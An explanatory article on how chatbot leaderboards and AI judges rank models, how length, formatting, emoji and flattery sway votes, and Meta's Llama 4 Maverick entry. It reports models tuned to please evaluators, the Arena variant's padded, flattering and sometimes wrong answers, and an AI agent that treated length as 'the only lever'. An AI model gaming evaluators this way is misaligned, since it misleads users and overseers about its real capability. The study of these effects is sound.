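# AI models tuned to please leaderboard voters and AI judges

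## How people and AI judges rank chatbots

Several public leaderboards rank AI chatbots by how much evaluators like their answers. On some, ordinary people read two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for one. On others, a language model judges the answers. Developers cite their positions on these leaderboards. Critics have accused some developers of fitting a model to the evaluators' tastes by making its answers longer, more heavily formatted, more enthusiastic or more flattering, so that it climbs the ranking without becoming more capable.

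Suppose a user asks what regular exercise does for health. One chatbot replies in a single sentence that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. Another praises the question, lists the same benefits under bold headings with a line of explanation for each, and ends with an emoji. The second answer tends to win. When people compared chatbots in blind pairs for *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the longer answer took 72% of the votes that picked a winner. AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared summaries of 200 articles and preferred the longer one in about 74% of decided pairs, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from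 Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government, and found that answers with more bold text, headers, lists and emoji won more often.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to make them more flattering while changing as little else as possible. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time.

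Buyers and developers treat a chatbot's rank as a measure of how capable it is. If changing the style of its answers can raise that rank, a company that picks the top-ranked chatbot may not get the most capable one, and every developer has a reason to train for style.

### A battle on Arena

Arena is the best known of the voting sites. LMSYS, a group that grew out of a collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and, in 2026, Arena. It had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study critical of the site.

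Each comparison on Arena is called a battle. An unpaid visitor types any prompt they like. The platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes four voting buttons: one for each model, one for a tie, and one marked "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, and Arena does not count votes cast after a visitor has seen them, according to its *FAQ*. The platform draws two new models for the next prompt.

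Some of the models in these battles have not been released. Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available, but the other may be an unreleased model with a code name. In this practice, called private testing, Arena gives the unreleased model's score only to its developer.

Because the models are anonymous, voters have little to judge except the two texts, and checking those is slow. In *Chatbot Arena*, the operators' own account of the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model and asked graduate students to judge them again, blind, using a search engine to check the facts. Each battle took the students three to five minutes. They agreed with the original voters in 73 to 83% of cases, and with one another in 79 to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed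 most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The students' agreement with the voters is decent for a crowd of volunteers, but style can sway voters who don't check the facts.

### From votes to a score

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If R_A and R_B are the Arena scores of models A and B, the chance that A beats B is

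```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B - R_A) / 400))
```

The 400 only sets the scale, making a lead of 400 points equal to odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points gives odds of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, so the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes between the two. In December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo stood at 1,217 and an earlier version of GPT-4 at 1,153. The 64-point gap implied that the newer model would win about 59% of their battles. Differences near the top are often much smaller, and a small change in vote share can produce one. A model that goes from winning 50% of votes against an equal opponent to winning 53% gains about 21 points.

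Arena's software finds the scores that make the votes people cast most probable. A win over a strong model therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and the method can rank two models that voters have never compared directly. The software also reweights battles so that a model does not benefit from how often the platform draws it. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Huang and colleagues, who modelled their voting site on Arena's, treated "both are bad" votes the same way.

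Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the site switched to the Bradley-Terry model because most language models, unlike chess players, don't change once released, so the order of the battles should not matter. The Bradley-Terry model also accepts extra terms alongside the models' strengths. Arena uses these terms for style control, which corrects for the influence of length and formatting on votes.

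An Arena score measures how a model compares with other models, not whether its answers are good. Adding 50 points to every model's score would not change any prediction about which model voters will prefer. Chen and colleagues followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters became harder to please, and for the same pair, the share who pressed "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The ranking did not reflect this, because in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

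### AI judges and their leaderboards

Human votes are slow to collect, so since 2023 developers who want to compare many versions of a model quickly have usually relied on an AI judge, which is a language model that decides which of two answers is better or grades a single answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) argued for this method. It found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It also found that judges could favour an answer because of its position or length.

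Three leaderboards of this kind recur in the disputes.

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in the same paper, consists of 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up, so the test covers a short conversation. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A.

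AlpacaEval gives a model 805 prompts and has GPT-4 compare each answer with a fixed one that GPT-4 itself wrote. The model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Longer answers raised the win rate, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) added a statistical correction for the difference in length. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that this correction raised the leaderboard's correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.93 to 0.98.

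*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts selected from 200,000 Arena prompts. An AI judge first writes its own answer to each prompt, then uses a five-point scale to rate the tested model's answer against a fixed baseline model's. It compares each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. A full run costs about $20.

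AI judges are cheap enough for a developer to test every candidate model before release. The low price also makes it easy to tune a model to a judge's preferences, because the developer can change the model's style, check how the judge rates it, and try again the same afternoon.

### How a developer changes a model's style

Developers train a chatbot in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and it gains most of its knowledge there. The resulting base model is poor at conversation, and the one in the experiment by Huang and colleagues did not even stop when its answer was complete. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers and then, usually, on preference data, pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Post-training shapes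 the tone, length and format of the model's answers.

Developers often train a chatbot on people's preferences using a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *JudgeBench* (2024) points out that a reward model scores each answer separately, unlike an AI judge that compares two answers. Reward models use the same Bradley-Terry formula as Arena, but apply it to answers instead of models, so the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

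A chatbot trained on a reward model's scores picks up any quirks in that model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, argue that it picks up formatting quirks first, because adding a list is far easier than improving its contents. A reward model they trained on data without lists chose the answer with a list 51% of the time. When examples favouring lists made up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. They then trained a small Llama chatbot on the scores of several such reward models. It used more lists and bold text afterwards in every case, even when they had filtered that formatting out of the reward model's data.

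A model's style can change a lot while its knowledge stays roughly the same. In the RSI Arena experiment, ten AI agents each post-trained the same base model, received people's votes on the result, and trained it further. For one agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the typical answer from its model went from 61 tokens (word fragments) to 508, and the model gained 172 points against a fixed reference model. Its benchmark results barely improved. The first round of training had closed 41% of the gap between the raw base model and NVIDIA's finished version, and the second closed 4 percentage points more. Another agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and began encouraging longer answers.

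The 172-point gain remains after a correction for length and formatting, so not all of it was a reward for padding. A fifth of the model's earlier answers had also been under 150 characters, which is often too short to be useful. A different agent's model gained 98 points with hardly any change in length.

A developer can even change a model's style without any training, by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's question.

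### Four practices that critics call gaming

Accusations of gaming a leaderboard cover at least four practices, and a developer can engage in any one of them without the others.

Arena's policy allows a developer to privately test several variants of a model, which differ in their final training or settings, before releasing any. Publishing only the variant that scored highest is called best-of-N selection. This selects partly for luck, because every score carries some random error and the highest of many is likely to have had a favourable one. Arena now labels such a score preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after the release. Those votes should correct for the luck, but they will not remove a lead that the variant owes to its manner.

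Developers can also train their models on leaderboard data. Arena publishes some of its conversations and votes for research, and it shares conversations with the developers whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models. Its policy openly presents this sharing as a service to developers. A model trained on those prompts may do better on Arena than it does with other users, because its training data overlaps with the test.

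A developer can train a model towards the evaluators' taste without leaderboard data, by using a reward model or an AI judge with similar preferences on any prompts. Developers can also do this unintentionally, because ordinary post-training rewards the answers that people prefer. If people prefer bold text, the model will learn to use it even if nobody at the company was thinking about a leaderboard. This makes it very hard for outsiders to establish intent.

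Submitting a model that differs from the released one is the most clear-cut of the four, and it was the central complaint about Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry of April 2025. The score may be accurate for the tested model, but the public gets a different one. Arena's current rules require a developer who wants a score listed at launch to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model.

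Only this last practice inherently breaks an Arena rule. The argument over the other three is about fairness and what a rank means. Training models to suit people's taste is the most contested, because a style that people like may be a real improvement. For example, a list of the benefits of exercise is easier to scan than a paragraph, and a longer answer may include the one thing the user needed. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper that presents the French arena, describes a taste for long, confident or emoji-filled answers as a possible bias but acknowledges that it is difficult to separate from genuine preference.

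Zilinskas and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with the votes. Models that use more formatting rank higher, which could be because formatting sways voters or because better models also organise their answers better. Correcting the ranking for formatting did not settle the question. It made the ranking agree slightly less well with all seven capability benchmarks they checked, but none of the differences was statistically clear. They conclude that only an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed could separate the two explanations.

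Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' preferences with people's in a small study, with 100 pairs of answers for each trait and three people judging every pair. Reward models and the human majority disagreed on list formatting in only about 15% of cases, so the models seem to have learned a preference that people share. They disagreed more than half the time on both jargon and vagueness.

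## The Llama 4 Maverick entry of April 2025

In April 2025 Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena score from a different version of the model. Meta does not dispute this. People still disagree about whether the company built that version to climb the leaderboard and whether it meant to mislead anyone.

### The announcement and the small print

On Saturday 5 April, Meta released two language models, Scout and Maverick, that anyone could download. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheap to run for its size. The launch announcement, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), credits Maverick with a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and, in the same sentence, cites "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is the older name for an Arena score.)

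That score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reports that Maverick's ranking above much larger models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, made some people suspicious enough to test it themselves.

The words "experimental chat version" hinted that the ranked model was not the one Meta had released, but the hint was easy to miss. Meta's launch materials also stated, in small print, that the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality". Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, reported in his launch-day blog post *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025) that Maverick was in second place, and later had to add a correction. He told The Verge, for its article *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that the score was "completely worthless to me", because nobody outside Meta could use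 the model that had received it.

Meta's sentence about cost was also misleading because the experimental version wrote much longer answers than the public one. Providers charge by the token, so at the same price per token, the experimental version's answers would have cost more.

Users noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), a newsletter article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, calls the Arena version's character "juvenile" but describes the public model as "quite smart", with a reasonable tone. Lambert thought the Arena version was hurting the whole release's reputation because it was the easiest to find and talk to.

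Technical faults added to the confusion. When Willison asked Scout to summarise an online discussion, one service returned looping nonsense, while another later produced a short but usable summary. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said that the companies hosting the models would need several days to get them working properly, so a bad answer from a hosted copy that week was weak evidence about the model itself. But faulty hosting can't explain the difference between the ranked model and the released one, since Meta's own announcement shows that they were separate versions.

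### Arena's response and the released battles

Arena responded in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted on 8 April. It wrote that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It added that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a version tuned to suit people's preferences. Arena promised to rank the downloadable version as well and to change its policies. It also released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes.

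The battles showed outsiders what voters had been rewarding. In *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), The Decoder found that the experimental version consistently gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoji. For *Feedback Forensics* (2025), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues later ran the public model on the same prompts and found that the experimental version was wordier and more enthusiastic in nearly every pair.

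A commenter on the newsletter of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had trouble finding an answer that did not open with praise such as "That's a very insightful question!" Simple questions often drew replies of 1,000 words or more, full of jokes and needless lists, and the actual answer might come 500 words in. The commenter guessed that the length also hid mistakes, because a user would notice "4+4=9" in the first line but might miss it in a long reply.

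In an essay attacking Arena, the data-labelling company Surge AI describes how the tuned Maverick responded when asked what time it was. The model avoided answering and produced several bulleted options with bold text and emoji, although a chatbot without access to a clock could have said so in one sentence.

Some of the winning answers were also wrong. Beebom's reporter read through the released battles and was baffled that voters consistently preferred Maverick's "often incorrect and overly verbose responses". The commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter complained that voters had chosen wrong answers in this style over correct ones in ordinary prose. People who look for bad answers tend to remember the worst ones, and neither the reporter nor the commenter counted how often wrong answers won.

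Surge AI describes two other Arena votes in which the worse answer won. It doesn't name the models, so Maverick may not have been involved in either. According to the winning answer in one vote, a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer was correct that they differ. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so anyone who followed the winning answer could end up with nearly twice as much batter as the pan should hold. In the other vote, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, and the losing answer placed it correctly.

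Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The graduate students who checked earlier battles for Chiang and colleagues disagreed with voters far less often. Surge AI also has a commercial reason to argue that unpaid volunteers make poor judges. Its examples show that a confident wrong answer can win a battle, but its 52% figure is an unreliable guide to how often that happens.

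### The public model's own score

The downloadable Maverick soon had its own place on the leaderboard. On 12 April, The Decoder reported that it ranked 32nd. Its Arena score was about 1,273, or 144 points below the experimental version's. The formula for Arena scores turns this gap into an expected share of votes:

```
P(experimental beats public) = 1 / (1 + 10^(-144/400)) ≈ 0.70
```

The two versions' scores predict that voters would choose the experimental one in about 70% of battles between them. This is an estimate, not a count of actual votes.

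A gap this large shows that voters clearly preferred the experimental version. Since both versions are Llama 4 Maverick, most of the gap probably comes from how Meta tuned them after pretraining. Some of it may also be luck, since Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena shortly before the release.

The gap does not show how much of the preference was for style. The experimental version may have given more helpful answers to some questions, and Meta has not explained in detail how it was made. When Arena's style control corrected for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, with a score of 1,307. That score is not directly comparable with the uncorrected 1,417, because the correction also changes other models' scores. Length and formatting seem to explain some of the experimental version's lead, but fifth is still far above 32nd. Style control did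 not correct for a flattering or enthusiastic tone, so the remaining lead could reflect either better content or a manner that voters liked.

Ranking 32nd also does not prove that the public Maverick was a poor model. The Decoder points out that many of the score differences on the board were marginal, and that even older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Maverick scored 49 on an index of seven standard tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point behind GPT-4o. It did much worse with long texts, correctly answering 28.1% of questions about stories of about 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That result would have been more useful than either Arena score to a developer choosing a model for long documents.

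### Meta's defence

Meta had disclosed that the ranked version was experimental, both in the announcement and in the entry's name on Arena. Even Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the name was correct and that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models at the time. According to Heise, Meta did not state clearly that the results did not apply to the freely available model. Arena made the same complaint, and tightened its rules only after the dispute.

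Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the Arena entry as "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena". By this account, Meta was trying to make a model that was better at conversation, and the high rank was a by-product. Gabriel added that Meta had now released its open version.

An anonymous poster on a Chinese-language forum, who claimed to have resigned from Meta, made the more serious accusation that the company's leaders had mixed benchmark test questions into Llama 4's post-training to hit internal targets. Al-Dahle replied that "that's simply not true and we would never do that", and blamed the uneven quality on hosting problems. The Arena entry is not evidence for the accusation, which concerns tests with fixed questions and answers. Arena's visitors write their own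 prompts, so there is no answer key to memorise.

In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview published on 29 April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mentioned to Meta's CEO that the released Maverick now ranked 35th on the leaderboard. Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version that could be "way at the top". He said the released version had "no tuning for that at all" and so ranked lower. He called many benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he considered a great model, was not near the top either.

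Zuckerberg also argued that Arena's prompts differ from what ordinary people ask a chatbot. He said that optimising too much for such leaderboards had "led us astray" and had not produced the best or most used product. Meta would instead judge its models by how people used and rated Meta AI, its own assistant. Patel objected that outsiders can't compare models on that measure. Zuckerberg answered that Meta might be able to run other companies' models in its product to compare them.

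Zuckerberg's account is hard to reconcile with Gabriel's. Gabriel presented the rank as something the chat version happened to achieve, but Zuckerberg spoke of tuning a version to top the leaderboard. His remark is the strongest public evidence that Meta aimed for a high rank, although he was speaking loosely and may have been describing the tuning's result rather than its purpose.

Meta's announcement says that the released Maverick's post-training ended with a light round of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model. Meta used it to improve response quality and to balance intelligence with conversational ability. The released model therefore had some training on preferences, and Zuckerberg claims only that Meta did not tune it for Arena.

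None of this shows that Meta set out to deceive. A company trying to hide the switch probably wouldn't have put "Experimental" in the model's name. But whatever the intention, it was misleading to promote Maverick with a score from a version Meta didn't release and disclose the difference only in the small print.

### Yann LeCun's account

In January 2026 the *Financial Times* published an interview with Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to launch a start-up. He said Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

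LeCun's remarks were blunter than anything Meta had said, but they may not have revealed much that was new, though headlines treated them as a confession of manipulation. Meta had already reported an Arena score from the experimental version alongside other results for the released one, which fits his description. If he meant that Meta also switched models between its other benchmarks, that would be a further charge, but he names none of those benchmarks in the published quotes. He did not say that Meta had trained on test questions.

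LeCun was also not close to the work. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had recently said he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama. He considers such models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and his start-up is pursuing a rival approach. But he was a senior figure at Meta during the release, and his is the most detailed public account of its consequences inside the company.

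LeCun said Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. Zuckerberg then sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, and many of its people left. In June 2025, as part of a $14 billion deal, Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead a new laboratory for its most advanced models. Meta also offered researchers at rival companies as much as $100 million to join. LeCun's account links the shake-up to the benchmark affair, but Llama 4 had disappointed people for other reasons too, and Meta had already delayed its launch several times because it fell short of internal expectations.

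### From Llama to Muse

Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. *Life After Llama* describes it as the first product of Meta's Superintelligence Labs and a break from Meta's practice of letting people download its models. It led on some health benchmarks and some multimodal ones, which combine images and text, but was weaker at coding and at tasks that take an AI agent many steps. Artificial Analysis (2026) independently found the same weakness. On its test of real-world work tasks, Muse Spark scored 1,427 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1,676.

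An updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, followed in July. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta promoted it by citing coding and reasoning benchmarks on which it beat Google's latest Gemini release, and that Zuckerberg emphasised its very low cost. *Meta Sparks A Price War* puts it sixth on Arena's text leaderboard with a score of 1,490, behind Claude Fable 5 at 1,505 and four versions of Claude Opus, and just ahead of a version of GPT-5.6 at 1,486. Its 15-point gap with Claude Fable 5 implies that voters would prefer Fable about 52% of the time.

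A switch like Maverick's would have been harder for outsiders to spot when the first Muse Spark came out. In 2025 they could download the public Maverick model and run it on the same prompts as the Arena version. Muse Spark's weights were closed, and it launched without a public API that independent researchers could use to repeat the comparison at scale.

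## How length, formatting, emoji and tone sway votes

Arena can study a model's style even when its weights are closed, because Arena has the two answers and the vote from every battle. In August 2024 its operators used these records to build style control, which corrects the ranking for length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method to explain why some models, including Claude, ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. The leaderboard has shown the corrected ranking by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues.

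### How style control works

Style control compares the two answers in a battle on four features: their length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the software divides the difference between the answers by their total:

```
(feature_A - feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)
```

This makes the difference relative. If one answer has 40 tokens and the other has 20, the result is 0.33. If they have 520 and 500, the result is only 0.02, although the gap is still 20 tokens. The software then rescales each feature's results so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a typical size for that difference across all battles.

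The four rescaled numbers go into an extended version of the Bradley-Terry model:

```
P(A beats B) = σ(β_A - β_B + γ·z)
```

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and z is the list of four style differences. The list γ contains one coefficient per feature, which measures how strongly a lead in that feature is associated with winning. The term γ·z is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its coefficient. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x)), turns any number into a probability. When the models are equally strong and their answers match in style, x is 0 and the probability is 50%.

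The software estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together, from the same votes. It can separate the two because a model's answers vary in length and formatting. Suppose two models meet in a thousand battles, and Model A wins more often when its answer is longer. Model A's strength is the same in every battle, so it can't explain the difference, and length gets a positive coefficient. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths, which predict how often each model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

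To see how much a coefficient matters, take the value of 0.238 that Arena's researchers estimated for length in April 2025. If two equally strong models write answers that differ only in length, and A's lead is one standard deviation, then

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(-0.238)) ≈ 0.56
```

The extra length raises A's chance from 50% to 56%. The coefficients are in natural log-odds, so multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts them to Arena points. The lead in length is worth about 41 points, and a model that had this lead in every battle would lose roughly that much of its score under style control.

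In August 2024 the coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A lead of one standard deviation in all three kinds of formatting was worth about 13 points in total, less than a third as much as the same lead in length.

Formatting may have influenced voters more than its small coefficients suggest. Longer answers usually have more lists, headers and bold text, so the regression divides one shared effect among several features. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. Zilinskas and colleagues found the same problem in French votes, where headers and lists each lost about 60% of their apparent effect once the regression included the other kinds of formatting. A single coefficient is therefore an unreliable estimate of how many votes a model would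 gain by adding lists. The problem affects the corrected ranking less, because that ranking removes the combined effect of all four features.

Outsiders can check the calculation because LMArena has published its ranking code, including the extension for style control, and a set of battles to run it on.

### Emoji and tone

Style control did not initially account for emoji or enthusiasm, two of the most noticed features of the experimental Maverick. In April 2025, the month of that dispute, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added both to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and called the result sentiment control. They counted the emoji in each answer and used an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort its tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, and "neutral" meant calm and factual.

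Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. They lost narrowly to very negative answers, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and are disappointed when it stays polite.

These win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. The regression accounts for both, and in it tone mattered much less than length. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and -0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. When Chen and colleagues dropped length and formatting from the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042, so part of the apparent preference for enthusiasm is hard to separate from a preference for long, formatted answers.

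The coefficient for emoji was -0.004, which is practically zero. A likely reason is that voters disagree about emoji. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 128,000 Arena battles with a model that lets tastes differ between users. They estimate that emoji help an answer slightly on average, but that 46% of users dislike them. A correction near zero is right for an overall rating, but emoji can still win or lose individual votes.

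Flattery is distinct from emoji use and a cheerful tone. In an independent analysis of Arena votes, Liu (2026) scored each answer for sycophancy and found no statistically significant link between the score and winning. Participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study likewise showed no clear preference for flattery. Liu's score relies on surface features of the text, though, so it may miss subtler flattery, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion.

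### Whether the effects have grown

Arena's own figures show little change in the effect of style between 2024 and 2025. The coefficient for length went from 0.249 to 0.238, a small difference given that the second regression also included emoji and tone. LMArena collected a new set of 140,000 battles from April to July 2025, and its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the style coefficients as "fairly stable" over time.

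Huang and colleagues re-estimated the four coefficients in October 2026, using votes on the models that AI agents had trained for RSI Arena.

| Feature | Arena, August 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | -0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | -0.007 |

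The results for length don't show a clear trend. The estimate was below Arena's 2024 value in the first round and above it in the second, but the difference was within the margin of error both times. Lists are the exception, with a coefficient at least seven times Arena's in both rounds and margins of error that exclude the 2024 value.

That could mean people have come to like lists more, but the RSI Arena figures are weak evidence about Arena's voters. They come from 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. Many of the voters were attending an AI conference, and ten of the eleven models were AI agents' versions of a single base model. The coefficient for bold text also fell from 0.223 to almost zero within days, which suggests the separate estimates for each kind of formatting are unreliable with so few votes.

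The longer answer won more often when the difference in length was large. In the first round, it won 57% of the decisive votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

The effects of style also depend on the task and on whether the user continues the conversation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site left style control off its web search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. In the French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a lead of one standard deviation in bold text went with 30% higher odds of winning when the user had sent only one message, but only 7% higher odds when the user had continued the conversation before voting. People may rely less on layout once they have seen more of what each model can do. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups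 of battles may differ in other ways.

### Style and accuracy

A well-formatted answer can be wrong, so it matters how much voters care about style compared with accuracy. Findeis and colleagues examined 10,000 English conversations that Arena collected in the summer of 2024. They used an AI model to pick which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as wordiness or factual accuracy, and then checked how well those picks matched the voters' choices.

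Their measure, called strength, multiplies the voters' agreement with the trait beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two answers. For example, if one answer is wordier in 80% of pairs, and voters choose it in 60% of those, the agreement beyond chance is 0.2 and the strength is 0.16.

Structured formatting had the highest strength, at 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16. Factual correctness came third at 0.11, just ahead of giving more examples and making more confident statements, both at 0.10. Acknowledging uncertainty or limitations scored -0.05, so voters tended to choose the answer that did less of it.

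This doesn't mean that voters care more about layout than about truth, because two answers often differ in length while being equally correct, and every such pair lowers the measured effect of correctness. To look at accuracy more directly, Fradkin and colleagues had an AI judge score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how a typical user would choose between two answers that were otherwise alike. Accuracy mattered more than any other feature, but mostly when an answer was badly wrong. An answer that scored 7 would beat one that scored 3 about 73% of the time, while a perfect answer would beat one that scored 7 only 57% of the time.

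With accuracy held fixed, an answer one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time. So extra length can make up for a few errors, but usually not for a mostly wrong answer. The accuracy scores also contain errors. When a second AI judge rescored a sample, it agreed with the first about 81% of the time on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high, but the two often disagreed about the middling ones.

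Experts are somewhat less swayed by style than non-experts. In MultiPref, a dataset that Findeis and colleagues also analysed, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo each judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. The strength of verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 for the two sets of expert judgements, 0.37 for both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The strength of structured formatting rose in the same order, from 0.22 for experts to 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may be using simpler rules of thumb. The differences are modest, though, and experts still clearly favoured the longer answer, so a leaderboard that replaced its volunteers with experts would still reward length.

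Users' preferences also seem to differ. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, but that 42% of users would prefer the one without. They also estimate that only 9% prefer shorter answers. The researchers infer these shares from patterns across battles and don't follow individual voters, so some of the variation may come from the same person wanting different things at different times.

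*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI answers with how they rated them. Length carried more weight in the ratings than any other feature, although the survey of people's priorities had not mentioned it. In their own words, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. Length carried less weight in the ratings of people who had more often asked for shorter answers in other conversations. So for at least some people, the preference for longer answers is a consistent taste rather than a result of hasty voting.

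### Where style control falls short

Style control cannot prove that length itself wins votes, because a longer answer may also explain its reasoning step by step, and people may be voting for the explanation. LMSYS gave this example when it introduced the method, called its analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. The study of emoji and tone eight months later was also observational.

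Fradkin and colleagues held accuracy fixed in their estimate, so longer answers do not win only because they are more often right. Longer answers could still win because they are more complete.

Liu used 140,000 LMArena battles to test whether longer answers win only because stronger models tend to write more. Liu trained a simple model to predict winners from eleven text features, but not the answers' meaning. Given a random winning answer and a random losing answer, it rated the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If style were only a sign of a stronger model, this figure should fall to about 50% when models are equally strong. For models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, it fell only to 58.5%.

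The weight on word count also dropped by 76% in these close matches, so a large part of the raw advantage of longer answers came from stronger models writing more. Style control already accounts for this by estimating each model's strength. Liu overstates the result in concluding that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant", because 58.5% is only a little better than guessing and evenly matched models can still differ in how well they answer a particular question.

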